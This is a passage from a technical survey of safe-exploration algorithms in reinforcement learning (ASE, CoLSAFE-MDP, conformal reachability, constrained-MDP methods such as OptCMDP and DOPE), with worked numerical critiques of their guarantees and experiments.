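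The proof shows that no step can remove any of the pairs on the route. The agent can reach all of them, because the route begins in the safe set. If some group of them had no possible transition out towards the safe set, an agent that entered the group could never return, which contradicts the assumption. Finally, every possible outcome of a pair on the route is either in the safe set or at another point on the route, so step 4 never finds an exit.

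Without this result, an agent might have all the evidence it needs for the best safe policy and still be confined to a smaller set. But completeness applies only to pairs that pass the radius test in step 1. Steps 2 to 5 use only the supports, so they would work just as well with the less demanding test that requires every outcome to have appeared.

### Known movements and unknown dangers

ASE's agent knows which actions are dangerous but not where its actions lead. A planetary rover may have the opposite problem if its engineers understand how it moves but nobody has measured the ground ahead. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies this case when the agent's movements are random. The agent knows all transition probabilities, and only the safety of each state and the value of reaching it are unknown.

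Like SafeMDP, their algorithm estimates the safety of unvisited states with a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant. This gives a set $I$ of states that are probably safe to be in. The agent still has to find out which of them it can safely enter and leave. For a current safe set $S$, the basic return operator is

$$r(S,I) = S \cup \big\{ x \in I : \exists a \ \text{ with } \ P(x' \in S) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ P(x' \in I) = 1 \big\},$$

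where $x'$ is the random next state after action $a$ in $x$. A state qualifies if a single action might bring the agent into $S$ and is certain not to take it out of $I$. The algorithm applies the operator again with the enlarged set in place of $S$, and continues until no more states qualify.

In the earlier example, with $S = \{h\}$ and $I = \{h,b,c\}$, the operator adds $b$ but not $c$, because the only action at $c$ that might lead towards home might also lead to the trap. Algorithm 2 needs a second pass to reject $c$ because it tests for a return and for an exit separately, whereas the operator requires the same action to pass both tests.

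The operator can still accept unsafe states. If the shortcut were the only action at $b$, then $b$ would qualify, since the agent might land in $h$ and both possible outcomes are in $I$. But the agent might instead land in $c$ and never get back. The algorithm therefore replaces $I$ with the states that qualified and starts again. In the second round, $c$ is no longer in $I$, so the shortcut fails the test and $b$ no longer qualifies.

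A second operator checks whether the agent can reach a state from the safe set using only actions whose possible outcomes are all states it can return from. If "go" had a small chance of ending in the trap, the agent could return safely from $b$ but could not safely go there.

The final set contains states, not state-action pairs, so the agent must still check each action. For example, $b$ is in the safe set, but taking "on" there would move the agent out of it. Shinde and colleagues plan routes as if each action always led to its most likely next state, and require every planned transition to stay among the returnable states. This requirement protects the agent only if it covers every possible outcome of each action. If the planner checked only the most likely outcome, "back" at $c$ would look like a reliable route to $b$.

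For continuous state spaces, they drop the return test because complicated sets are hard to track there. They say the agent then loses its guarantee of finishing the task but remains safe at every moment. This claim seems too strong unless the agent can always stop, because the return test also excludes states that are harmless in themselves but leave the agent with no safe next action, such as the moment when a tightrope walker loses balance.

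### CoLSAFE-MDP

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) assumes even simpler transitions. They are deterministic and the agent knows them, so a way back is a path in a known graph. The agent does not know each state's safety or reward in advance, but it gets a noisy measurement of both in every state it visits.

The CoLSAFE-MDP algorithm is designed to save computing time. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSAFE-MDP instead uses a Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which estimates each state's safety as a weighted average of the measurements within a distance $\lambda$ of it. The algorithm keeps a few running totals for every state, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby states, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has collected.

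With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of every estimate stays below

$$\beta_t(s) = L\lambda + \frac{\sigma}{\kappa_t(s)} \sqrt{2\,\big(1+\nu_t(s)\big)\, \ln\!\Big(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+\nu_t(s)}\Big)} .$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, $\sigma$ measures the noise, $\kappa_t(s)$ is the sum of the weights, and $\nu_t(s)$ is the sum of their squares. The second term shrinks as measurements accumulate, but the first does not, because averaging over a neighbourhood blurs real differences within it.

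The agent explores until its uncertainty about every state in the certified set is at most $2\bar\beta$, where the designer can choose any $\bar\beta$ above $L\lambda$. If $N$ measurements near a state are enough to bring its error bound down to $\bar\beta$, exploration ends after at most

$$D\,|S|\,N$$

steps, where $D$ is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between two certified states. The agent always heads for a state that is still too uncertain. It can choose each state at most $N$ times before the uncertainty there is low enough, and each trip takes at most $D$ steps.

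Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 20 by 20 grid with $L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $\sigma = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With these values and $\bar\beta = 0.1$, $N = 97$. If the longest route takes 38 steps, as on an open grid, the limit is about 1.5 million steps. They point out that exploration is faster in practice because each measurement also helps with neighbouring states.

The guarantee on reward is weak with these settings. The agent's final policy is worth at most $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ less than the best safe policy, provided that policy stays among the states the agent has certified. Since $\bar\beta$ must exceed 0.08, the permitted loss at $\gamma = 0.99$ is more than 16 even with unlimited data, out of a highest possible total of 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

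They compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, an algorithm that Akifumi Wachi and Yanan Sui published in 2020. SNO-MDP also explores first and pursues reward afterwards, but it uses Gaussian processes. On the synthetic grid, the two reached similar rewards without entering an unsafe state. CoLSAFE-MDP was much faster to compute but needed more iterations. For a second test, Murali and colleagues used height data from Mars and counted slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe:

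| Mars test | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learnt policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, pursuing reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The saving in computing time is convincing, but the claim that CoLSAFE-MDP finds nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful. The map has 1,600 squares (40 by 40), so it cannot contain the 1,979 safe ones reported. A sixth of the squares are unsafe, which leaves about 1,333, at most twice SNO-MDP's total. SNO-MDP also ran with a rule that stops expanding the safe set once the best plan leads back into it, so its set is smaller partly by design.

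The single violation is too little evidence to compare the two methods' safety. CoLSAFE-MDP's guarantee also depends on a Lipschitz constant that Murali and colleagues reused from the synthetic grid. Near the 29-degree limit, this constant implies that the slope changes by only about 3.5 degrees between points one bandwidth apart, and it could easily change more than that at a crater rim.

Whether faster computation is worth the extra measurements depends on the machine. A slow rover gains little from it, but computation time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements eventually becomes too long for any agent that keeps all its data.

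### Safety for a limited number of steps

All these sets are meant to keep the agent safe forever, so the agent needs to know either a minimum transition probability or the transitions themselves. If it only has to stay safe for $N$ steps with high probability, it needs neither. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for *$(N,\epsilon)$-probabilistic controlled invariant sets*, in which every state has a policy that keeps the agent inside the set for the next $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

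Their agent knows which region is safe but not the transition probabilities. It does know that the environment is a *linear MDP*, which has the same structure as the ski runs made of ice and powder. For each state-action pair, the agent knows $d$ numbers, called *features*, that describe how much each of $d$ shared factors contributes to the transition probabilities, but it doesn't know the factors themselves. Unlike the proportions of ice and powder, the features may be negative. (The method also covers continuous states.)

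In such an environment, the chance of staying in a given set after an action is a weighted sum of the action's $d$ features. The agent has to estimate only these $d$ weights, and it can use data from any action to do so. The features serve the same purpose as analogies, and they can be just as misleading if the designer chooses them badly.

For a given set $\Omega$, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. With no steps left, the chance of staying in $\Omega$ is 1 for every state inside it. For each earlier step, the algorithm uses least squares to estimate the chance of staying in $\Omega$ after each action, subtracts an allowance for error, and keeps the highest result. The allowance is large for actions whose features are rare in the data. The algorithm then removes states whose final result is below $1-\epsilon$ and starts again with the smaller set, because entering a removed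 state now counts as a failure.

As in pessimistic planning, the errors add up over the steps. Suppose every action has its own feature, all actions are perfectly safe, and the allowance after $n$ samples is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is optimistic. Certifying a state for 100 steps with $\epsilon = 0.05$ then requires an allowance of at most 0.0005 per step, and therefore 4 million samples of each action. The theorem also requires independent data for each of the 100 steps, because the estimate for one step depends on the data used for the next.

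Searching for a good set creates another statistical problem, because an agent that tries many sets on the same data may choose one that looks safe only by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to find a set and fresh data to test it once. If the set passes, the confidence $\eta$ applies to it.

But each test has its own chance of error. With $\eta = 0.95$ and ten independent tests, the probability of at least one wrong certificate could be as high as 40%. A designer can limit this probability by dividing a fixed failure probability among the tests, as with repeated checks of a confidence interval. The fresh data must also come from new starts, and the agent's run may end or restart if it leaves the set. Restarting is practical in a simulator or a laboratory, but not after a real helicopter crashes.

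A guarantee for $N$ steps also allows risks to accumulate. Suppose "back" were the only action at $c$ in the earlier example. From $c$, the agent would get to $b$ with probability 0.9 and could then stay safe forever. So for any $N$, the states $h$, $b$ and $c$ form an invariant set with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An agent that renews the guarantee at each step is allowed to travel from $b$ to $c$ and back any number of times, but it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten such trips. Algorithm 2 prevents this by never allowing the first trip.

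Hashimoto and colleagues warn of a related problem with longer horizons, where each action in their plan is safe enough only if the agent follows it with a suitable one. An agent that picks any permitted action at each step, without regard to the others, may lose the guarantee for the whole $N$ steps.

Conformal reachability needs no model of the transitions. The designer first predicts, by any method, the path that a fixed policy will take, then records $n$ real runs of the policy and notes the greatest distance between each run's path and the prediction. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its greatest distance is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$. With 99 recorded runs, it is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest of the recorded distances with probability at least 95%. If every point within that distance of the predicted path is safe,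 the next run is safe with probability at least 95%.

This requires no minimum transition probability, features or smoothness, and a poor prediction only makes the distance larger. But the 95% is an average over possible sets of recorded runs, and it applies to each new run separately, so twenty more runs may well include a failure. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 recorded runs, and a failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

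The main obstacle for exploration is the condition that the next run resemble the recorded ones. An agent breaks this condition when it changes its policy to visit new places, and recording runs of the new policy means trying it before anyone knows that it is safe.

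## Choosing which safe actions to explore

Algorithm 2 adds a state-action pair to the safe set only once the agent has enough evidence about it, and most of that evidence has to come from practising similar actions. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and $\tau = 0.1$, an agent that practised everything it knows to be safe could need about 2.3 billion samples to bring every pair's radius down to $\tau/2$. Many of those samples would be in states the agent never needs to visit.

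Roderick and colleagues say that to do better, an agent must decide which untried actions are worth certifying as safe and which safe actions to practise for evidence about them. The second decision is circular. The agent can certify an untried action only if it knows a way back from it, so it should practise actions similar to those on the way back. But it needs that practice to learn where actions lead, and until it knows that, it can't tell which ones are on the way back.

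### Which actions to certify

ASE uses optimism to choose which actions to certify, just as MBIE uses it to choose what to explore. It computes an *optimistic goal policy*, the policy with the highest value in the most favourable model that the data allow. It then finds $\overline{Z}_{\text{goal}}$, the set of all state-action pairs that this policy could visit from the starting state in that model. Looking $|S|$ steps ahead is enough to find them all, because the shortest route to a state never passes through the same state twice.

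If the whole list lies inside the safe set, the agent has nothing left to certify. Otherwise, the policy leaves the safe set through one or more *edge pairs*, which are untried actions in states already in the set. ASE tries to certify only the edge pairs on the list.

Suppose a skier's safe set contains the lift, the groomed run and a practice area with a powder slope, an icy slope and a footpath. Two untried runs start at the summit. The north run earns 1 point, the south run 0.75 and the groomed run 0.5. In the most favourable model, the north run leads straight back to the summit, so the optimistic policy takes it every time. The north run is therefore the only edge pair on the list, and the skier ignores the south run for now, even if it would be easier to certify.

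The optimistic policy may be based on a badly wrong guess about where the north run leads. This doesn't endanger the skier, who uses the policy only to decide what to practise. As practice rules out favourable models, the policy changes and the skier practises something else.

### Which safe actions to practise

To find out what to practise, ASE runs a breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away before anything two steps away. The search starts from the edge pairs on the list:

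1. If a pair's confidence radius is above $\tau/2$, the agent doesn't yet know where the pair can lead. ASE marks for practice every pair in the safe set whose analogy with it has $\Delta < \tau/4$.
2. If the radius is small enough, the agent knows every state the pair can lead to. ASE puts all the actions in those states into the next layer of the search, leaving out pairs that it has already examined, certified or ruled out.
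3. If the current layer has produced something to practise, the search stops. Otherwise it continues with the next layer until none is left.

At first, the skier doesn't know where the north run leads, so the search marks the powder slope, which resembles it. After enough practice there, the skier knows that the north run ends either in a bowl or in a clearing. The next search examines every action available in these two places. Both have a footpath, and the bowl also has an icy gully, so the skier practises on the footpath and the icy slope. If the skier learns from this that the footpaths lead back to the base, Algorithm 2 adds the north run and both footpaths to the safe set together.

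This avoids the circularity because the skier practises for every possible way back without knowing which one will work. Any way back has to begin with an action in the bowl or the clearing, and the search examines every such action. But the skier also practises for the gully, which turns out to be unnecessary. Roderick and colleagues cannot rule out that the search will eventually cover the entire safe set, although they report that it didn't in their experiments.

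The limit of $\tau/4$ on $\Delta$ keeps the agent from practising the same action forever. After $m$ visits to a safe pair, the pair's own radius is at most $\tau/4$. Adding a $\Delta$ below $\tau/4$ gives a total below $\tau/2$, so the search requires no more practice. The limit also excludes some useful analogies. If $\tau = 0.1$, an analogy with $\Delta = 0.04$ could certify an action after enough practice, but ASE never directs the agent to do that practice.

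### Setting actions aside

The search may also find nothing to practise, for example if nothing in the practice area resembles the footpaths or the gully. ASE then marks the north run as unsafe, gives it a reward of minus infinity and computes a new optimistic policy. That policy takes the south run, so the search starts again from there. Each round rules out at least one more state-action pair, so there can be at most $|S||A|$ rounds over the agent's lifetime.

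ASE has failed to find evidence that would certify the north run as safe, which does not show that the run is dangerous. Roderick and colleagues prove that this failure is enough to exclude the run from $Z_{\text{safe}}$, assuming that some return path exists on which every pair has a close counterpart in the current safe set. If the run belonged to $Z_{\text{safe}}$ and pairs on the way back still needed practice, the search would have reached one of them and marked its counterpart. If no pair needed practice, Algorithm 2 would already have certified the run.

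When the assumption is false, ASE can permanently rule out a harmless action, because it never reconsiders an action it has marked as unsafe. For instance, the south run may lead to a path that resembles the footpaths in the north. A skier who certified the south run could practise on that path and might then certify the north run, but ASE has already discarded the north run.

A designer could avoid this mistake by clearing the list of discarded actions, except those with negative rewards, whenever the safe set grows. The agent would stay safe because it would still act only within the safe set. The set can grow at most $|S||A|$ times, so the extra computation would be polynomial.

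### When the agent practises and when it pursues reward

At each step, ASE follows one of three policies:

| Policy | When the agent follows it | Rewards used to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | $\overline{Z}_{\text{goal}}$ contains a pair outside the safe set | 1 for pairs marked for practice, 0 for other safe pairs |
| Switch | All of $\overline{Z}_{\text{goal}}$ is safe, but the agent is in a state outside it | 1 for pairs in $\overline{Z}_{\text{goal}}$, 0 for other safe pairs |
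| Goal | All of $\overline{Z}_{\text{goal}}$ is safe, and the agent is in one of its states | The real rewards, except minus infinity for unsafe pairs |

The skier follows the explore policy to reach the powder slope and practise there. Once the north run and the way back are certain, the switch policy takes the skier back to a state that the goal policy uses, such as the summit. The skier then follows the goal policy and takes the north run.

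The explore and switch policies are both computed with a reward of minus infinity for every state-action pair outside the safe set, so neither ever chooses one. The goal policy is computed without this penalty for pairs that are merely uncertified, so the agent follows it only after certifying every pair the policy could lead it to. A skier who set out for the goal earlier would have to turn back at the edge of the safe set to practise.

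The agent keeps learning while it follows the goal policy. If new samples change the optimistic policy so that it leaves the safe set again, the agent returns to exploring.

The explore and switch policies also need their own discount factor, because practice may be many steps away. Roderick and colleagues set it to $c^{1/H}$, where $H$ is a planning horizon and $c$ is a constant of at most 1/4. With $H = 100$ and $c = 1/4$, the discount factor is about 0.986, and practice 100 steps away keeps a quarter of its value.

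### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Roderick and colleagues states that ASE meets the Safe-PAC-MDP standard. The number of steps on which the agent falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the safe-optimal policy is at most

$$O\!\left( H\, m\, |S||A|\, \frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)} \ln\frac{1}{\delta} \right).$$

Here $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The limit on the number of updates per pair is

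$$m = O\!\left( \frac{|S|}{\tilde\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\tilde\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{|S||A|}{\tilde\epsilon} \right), \qquad \tilde\epsilon = \min\!\big(\tau,\ \epsilon(1-\gamma)^2,\ 1/H^2\big),$$

and the planning horizon is

$$H = O\!\left( \max\Big\{ H_{\text{com}} \log H_{\text{com}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)} \Big\} \right).$$

$H_{\text{com}}$ is the polynomial limit on travel time that Roderick and colleagues assume within communicating sets.

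Much as for R-Max, the proof shows that whenever the agent isn't acting near-optimally, it has a fair chance of learning something by trying a state-action pair with fewer than $m$ visits. An exploring agent has at least an even chance of trying such a pair within about $H^2$ steps. An agent that follows the goal policy either acts near-optimally or has a probability of at least $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/4$ of trying such a pair within $H$ steps. At most $m|S||A|$ of these visits can occur. The agent also needs the switch policy only a limited number of times, because it never leaves the states of the goal policy without trying such a pair.

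(The published bound is slightly too low. Because exploring and switching can take about $H^2$ steps, the proof gives $H^2$ where the theorem has $H$. The lemma that determines $m$ also has $\delta$ inside the logarithm, but the theorem leaves it out. Both corrected bounds are still polynomial.)

Each term in $\tilde\epsilon$ serves a different purpose. A radius of about $\tau$ is small enough to establish the supports, and one of about $\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2$ is small enough for near-optimal rewards. The term $1/H^2$ ensures that the agent reaches the places where it plans to practise. If every radius is at most $\beta$, the agent's estimate of a plan's total reward over $H$ steps can be wrong by up to $\beta H^2$. If the radii are too large, an optimistic agent might keep trying a short cut that doesn't exist. A radius of $1/H^2$ requires about $H^4$ samples, so doubling the horizon multiplies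 the number of samples by 16.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and travel times are short. Ignoring constant factors, $H$ is then about 100 and $1/H^2$ is 0.0001, which is smaller than the other two terms. The first part of $m$ alone is therefore $|S| \cdot 10^8$. With ten states and four actions, this is a billion visits to each of 40 state-action pairs, or 40 billion visits in total. A robot that takes ten actions a second would need about 127 years to make them. The bound on the number of sub-optimal steps is even larger, about $2 \times 10^{15}$ for $\delta = 0.05$.

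The theorem establishes that learning takes polynomial time, but it can't be used to estimate how much practice a real agent needs. It also doesn't reflect any benefit from choosing carefully what to practise, since the bound allows $m$ visits to every state-action pair, relevant or not. Roderick and colleagues show that benefit through experiments.

### Which assumptions matter for safety

Some of ASE's assumptions protect the agent from harm, whereas others only ensure that it eventually earns nearly as much as the safe-optimal policy:

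| Assumption | Needed for | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Negative rewards mark every danger | Safety and near-optimality | ASE may certify a harmful action |
| The initial set $Z_0$ is safe | Safety and near-optimality | Practice can cause an accident |
| Every possible transition has probability at least $\tau$ | Safety and near-optimality | ASE may treat a rare outcome as impossible |
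| The analogies are correct | Safety and near-optimality | Practice may certify an action that behaves differently |
| $Z_0$ is communicating | Near-optimality | The agent may cut itself off from actions it needs to practise |
| $Z_{\text{safe}}$ is communicating | Near-optimality | Part of $Z_{\text{safe}}$ is out of reach, for the benchmark policy as well as the agent |
| Travel time is polynomial | Near-optimality | Learning may take exponentially long |
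| Return paths have close analogues | Near-optimality | ASE may discard safe actions permanently |

If only the last four are false, the agent remains safe but loses time or reward. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a small $Z_0$, a low $\tau$ and a large $\Delta$ for each analogy. But these choices make learning harder, and can leave the agent with nothing useful to practise, because a smaller initial set contains fewer actions and a lower $\tau$ requires closer analogies. Return paths need counterparts with $\Delta$ of at most 0.025 if $\tau = 0.1$, and at most 0.0025 if $\tau = 0.01$.

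### The experiments with ASE

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in the two simulated worlds mentioned earlier. The grid world has a central island of 7 by 7 cells and four outer islands of 5 by 5 cells, one on each side. A one-cell-wide strip of dangerous cells separates each outer island from the central one. The agent can step one cell or jump two, and it lands to one side of its target 60% of the time. Its goal is on one of the outer islands.

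The agent starts with most of the central island as its safe set. Two cells are analogous for the same action if they are at most five cells apart. The far edge of an outer island is six cells from the central island, so at the start the agent can't learn everything it may need. It has to certify the near part of the outer island as safe first and then practise there.

In the platform game, the first of three islands has sand, ice and concrete surfaces, and the goal is on the last island. The agent jumps high from concrete, low from sand, and high or low with equal probability from ice. Only a jump from concrete is high enough to reach the next island. The agent has no control in the air, so after a bad jump it can no longer avoid reaching a dangerous state.

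Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with MBIE, R-Max and ε-greedy, which mixes greedy choices with random ones. All three used very large penalties for danger, as well as ASE's analogies, because exploration would otherwise have taken far too long. No earlier algorithm guaranteed both safety and near-optimal reward under unknown random transitions, so they made safe baselines by restricting R-Max and ε-greedy to the certified set. Another baseline, Undirected ASE, tries to certify actions in every direction instead of only those on the optimistic policy's route.

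The accident counts given earlier, which average from 83 to 5,016 unsafe states, are for the three unsafe methods. ASE and the three safe baselines had no accidents. Large penalties didn't prevent the accidents, because a penalty deters an agent only from actions it expects to end badly. Two of the safe baselines, the safe versions of R-Max and ε-greedy, explore without any guidance from a goal, so the safety comes from the certified set, not from how ASE chooses what to practise.

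That choice improves efficiency. Over five trials in each world, ASE took far fewer sub-optimal steps than the other safe methods before it settled on a good policy. The comparison with Undirected ASE is the most informative, because the two algorithms differ only in which edge pairs they consider. In the grid world, Undirected ASE tried to expand towards all four outer islands, although only one contains the goal. In the platform game, ASE practised only on the right-hand side of the first island, where the concrete is, whereas the safe version of R-Max also explored the rest.

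The clean safety record is limited evidence that ASE is safe, because ASE ran only ten times, and ten clean runs would still be fairly likely if it failed one time in ten. Both worlds also lack rare outcomes. As described, the least likely outcome of any action has a probability of 30% in the grid world and 50% in the game. If the rarest outcome had a probability of 1% instead of 30%, ASE's test for certifying an action would need about 900 times as many samples. The experiments show that goal-directed exploration can work in small worlds where every outcome is common, but they don't show that it remains practical when the dangerous outcomes are rare.

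### Other ways to explore towards a goal

Most earlier methods expanded the safe set for its own sake. SafeMDP sends the agent to safe states that might enlarge the set. Among such states, SNO-MDP, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), and CoLSAFE-MDP, the algorithm of Murali and colleagues, choose the one with the widest confidence interval for safety. A measurement there would reduce uncertainty most, but this rule ignores whether the states it could add to the safe set are useful to the agent. *ActSafe* (2024) also separates expansion from the pursuit of reward. Its agent expands the safe set for a fixed number of episodes and only then pursues reward.

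Exploring everything first makes sense if the agent will later have many goals, because it can reuse the map for all of them. If it has only one goal, much of that exploration may be wasted.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) covers both full and goal-directed exploration. In the goal-directed version, the agent selects the best location that it hasn't proved unsafe. If it can't yet certify that location as safe, it goes to the nearest certified location to it, updates its estimates and selects again. It stops once it achieves its objective, even if it could still certify more locations.

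The closest safe location is not always the best place to learn. The safe place closest to a high tightrope is the roof beside it, but a tightrope walker would learn more by practicing on a rope on the ground. The method lets its user choose how to measure distance, so the user could base it on similarity instead, which would make the method more like ASE's use of analogies.

Shinde and colleagues direct exploration under random transitions whose probabilities the agent already knows. A separate exploration algorithm supplies a target, without having to consider safety. The agent ranks the states that may be safe but that it has not certified, using a rule of thumb such as how close they are to the target. Starting with the highest-ranked states, it looks for a certified state that meets two conditions:

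- The agent is still uncertain about the state's exact safety value.
- The state is close enough that a favourable measurement there could show a high-ranked state to be safe.

The agent goes to such a state, takes a measurement and ranks the remaining states again. If it certifies that the target is safe, it can go there directly. A misleading ranking slows exploration but doesn't affect safety. The method resembles ASE's choice of edge pairs, but it doesn't have to search for a way back as ASE does. An agent that knows all transitions can compute the possible return routes and only has to check that the states along them are safe. ASE faces the circular problem because its agent doesn't know where its actions lead.

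Some later work deals with unknown transitions. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) learns both the transitions and safety, without a prior model of either, for random systems in continuous time and space. The method guarantees safety and accurate estimates, so it explores to learn a good model rather than to reach a particular goal.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes an agent that keeps one set of policies that are certainly safe and another of policies that may be safe. The agent aims to expand the first set, within a limited number of rounds, to include every policy that is safe by a chosen margin. It can't find a safe policy if gathering the necessary evidence requires first following policies that may be unsafe. An agent can sometimes get such evidence safely by analogy. In the grid world, it can practise jumps in the middle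 of the central island, where a bad landing does no harm, before it first jumps over the dangerous cells.

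## Keeping expected cost within a limit while learning

ASE rejects every action that might lead to danger, however unlikely. Some systems cannot work under this rule, and others do not need it. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a wireless transmitter that has to limit its average radiated power and a self-driving car that has to limit how often it brakes. A constrained MDP suits such tasks because it limits only the expected total cost. An agent can learn in one without analogies or a minimum transition probability.

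Most of this work assumes that the agent learns in episodes. The agent starts each episode in the same state, follows one policy for $H$ steps and then starts again. A trap can therefore hold the agent for at most the rest of one episode. For example, a skier who gets stranded in the valley is back at the summit the next morning. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most a limit $\alpha$.

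### Planning with occupancy measures

Ordinary value iteration doesn't work with a cost limit, because the best action in one state depends on how much cost the agent expects elsewhere. The best policy may also have to be random. Suppose the skier makes one run per episode, and getting stranded has a cost of 1. The unmarked run earns 1 point and has an expected cost of 0.1, while the groomed run earns 0.5 and has no cost. With a limit of 0.05, a skier who can't randomize has to take the groomed run, but the best policy is to toss a fair coin between the two runs, which earns 0.75 on average.

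Planners solve this problem with *occupancy measures*. The occupancy $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. The planning problem is then to maximise

$$\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le \alpha ,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost. The occupancies also have to fit the transition probabilities, so the chance of being in a state must equal the chance of arriving there:

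$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} T_{h-1}(s',a',s)\, q_{h-1}(s',a') .$$

These expressions are all linear in $q$, so the problem is a linear program, like the exploration problem that Moldovan and Abbeel solved in 2012. The agent recovers its policy by dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of state $s$ at that step.

If the agent doesn't know $T$, the second equation multiplies two unknowns and is no longer linear. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, avoid this by using the probability of a whole transition, $z_h(s,a,s') = q_h(s,a)\,T_h(s,a,s')$, as the variable. If the agent's estimate of a transition probability is $\hat T$ and its confidence interval has half-width $b$, the interval becomes

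$$(\hat T - b) \sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y) \ \le\ z_h(s,a,s') \ \le\ (\hat T + b) \sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y) .$$

The agent knows $\hat T$ and $b$, so these conditions are linear too. The solution gives both a policy and the model in the model set under which that policy performs best.

The program has about $|S|^2|A|H$ variables, which is 8,000 for 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, but 80 million for 1,000 states. Efroni and colleagues also give a smaller version with about $|S||A|H$ variables, or 80,000 with 1,000 states. It plans in the estimated model, but raises the estimated rewards and lowers the estimated costs of uncertain actions. Its guarantee is worse than the first program's when there are many states.

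### Optimism about cost leads to violations

OptCMDP, an algorithm that Efroni and colleagues built on the larger program, replans before every episode and assumes that each action has the lowest cost consistent with the data. The best safe policy therefore always remains among the agent's options, as do policies that look safe only because the agent underestimates their cost. The agent learns that these policies are unsafe by running them.

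The usual measure of lost reward is *regret*, here the total difference in expected reward between the best safe policy and the policies the agent follows. With high probability, OptCMDP's regret and its total excess cost over $K$ episodes both grow no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. The average excess cost per episode therefore falls towards zero, but the bound on the total doubles whenever the number of episodes quadruples.

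The total excess over the limit depends on whether episodes below the limit can offset those above it. If the limit is 2 and the agent alternates between policies that cost 3 and 1, the total excess is zero with offsetting but grows by 1 every two episodes without it. OptCMDP's bound allows no offsetting. Efroni and colleagues also studied faster algorithms that penalize cost and increase the penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, but for these they could prove only a bound with offsetting.

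### No violation in any episode

To stay within the limit from the first episode, the agent must already know a *strictly safe* policy, one with an expected cost $\beta$ below $\alpha$. This policy may earn very little. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, start from such a policy and combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a surcharge to the estimated cost of every state-action pair:

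$$(1 + H|S|)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the pair at that step and $Z$ is a logarithmic term. The factor $H$ covers the worst result of misjudging a transition, which is that every remaining step has the maximum cost. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's penalty, the surcharge saves the agent from having to search for the worst model.

The agent then follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose estimated cost, including the margin added for uncertainty, is at most $\alpha$. If the confidence bounds hold, the true expected cost is also within the limit in every episode. The reward bonus has to be unusually large because the best safe policy's estimated cost, with the margin, may exceed $\alpha$ for a long time. During that time, the optimistic reward of the policy the agent chooses must still at least match the best safe policy's expected reward.

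At first even the known safe policy fails the test, so the agent repeats it until its surcharged cost falls below the midpoint between $\beta$ and $\alpha$. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a billion planned episodes. Even if the safe policy visits the same ten state-action pairs every time, the agent has to repeat it about 140 million times. With $\beta = 1.9$, it would need about 14 billion repetitions, so it would never try any other policy.

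Bura and colleagues found the same problem when they implemented OptPess-LP, which kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, is also optimistic about the transitions, which encourages it to explore despite the amounts added to its cost estimates. Its regret bound is lower by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$, and in their simulations it did much better than OptPess-LP without violating the limit.

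### Mixing a new policy with the safe one

The agent doesn't have to wait until a new policy passes the test. It can toss a weighted coin before each episode, then follow either the safe policy or the new one until the episode ends. Let $w$ be the pessimistic cost of the new policy and $\lambda$ the probability of choosing the safe one. The expected cost of the episode is then at most $\lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)w$, and this stays within the limit if

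$$\lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)w \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda \ge \frac{w-\alpha}{w-\beta} .$$

The agent uses the smallest weight that satisfies this condition, or zero if $w$ is already within the limit. For $\alpha = 2$ and at most 10 steps per episode, the weights are:

| Pessimistic cost $w$ of the new policy | Weight of the safe policy, $\beta = 1$ | Weight of the safe policy, $\beta = 1.9$ |
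|---|---|---|
| 10 (nothing known) | 0.89 | 0.99 |
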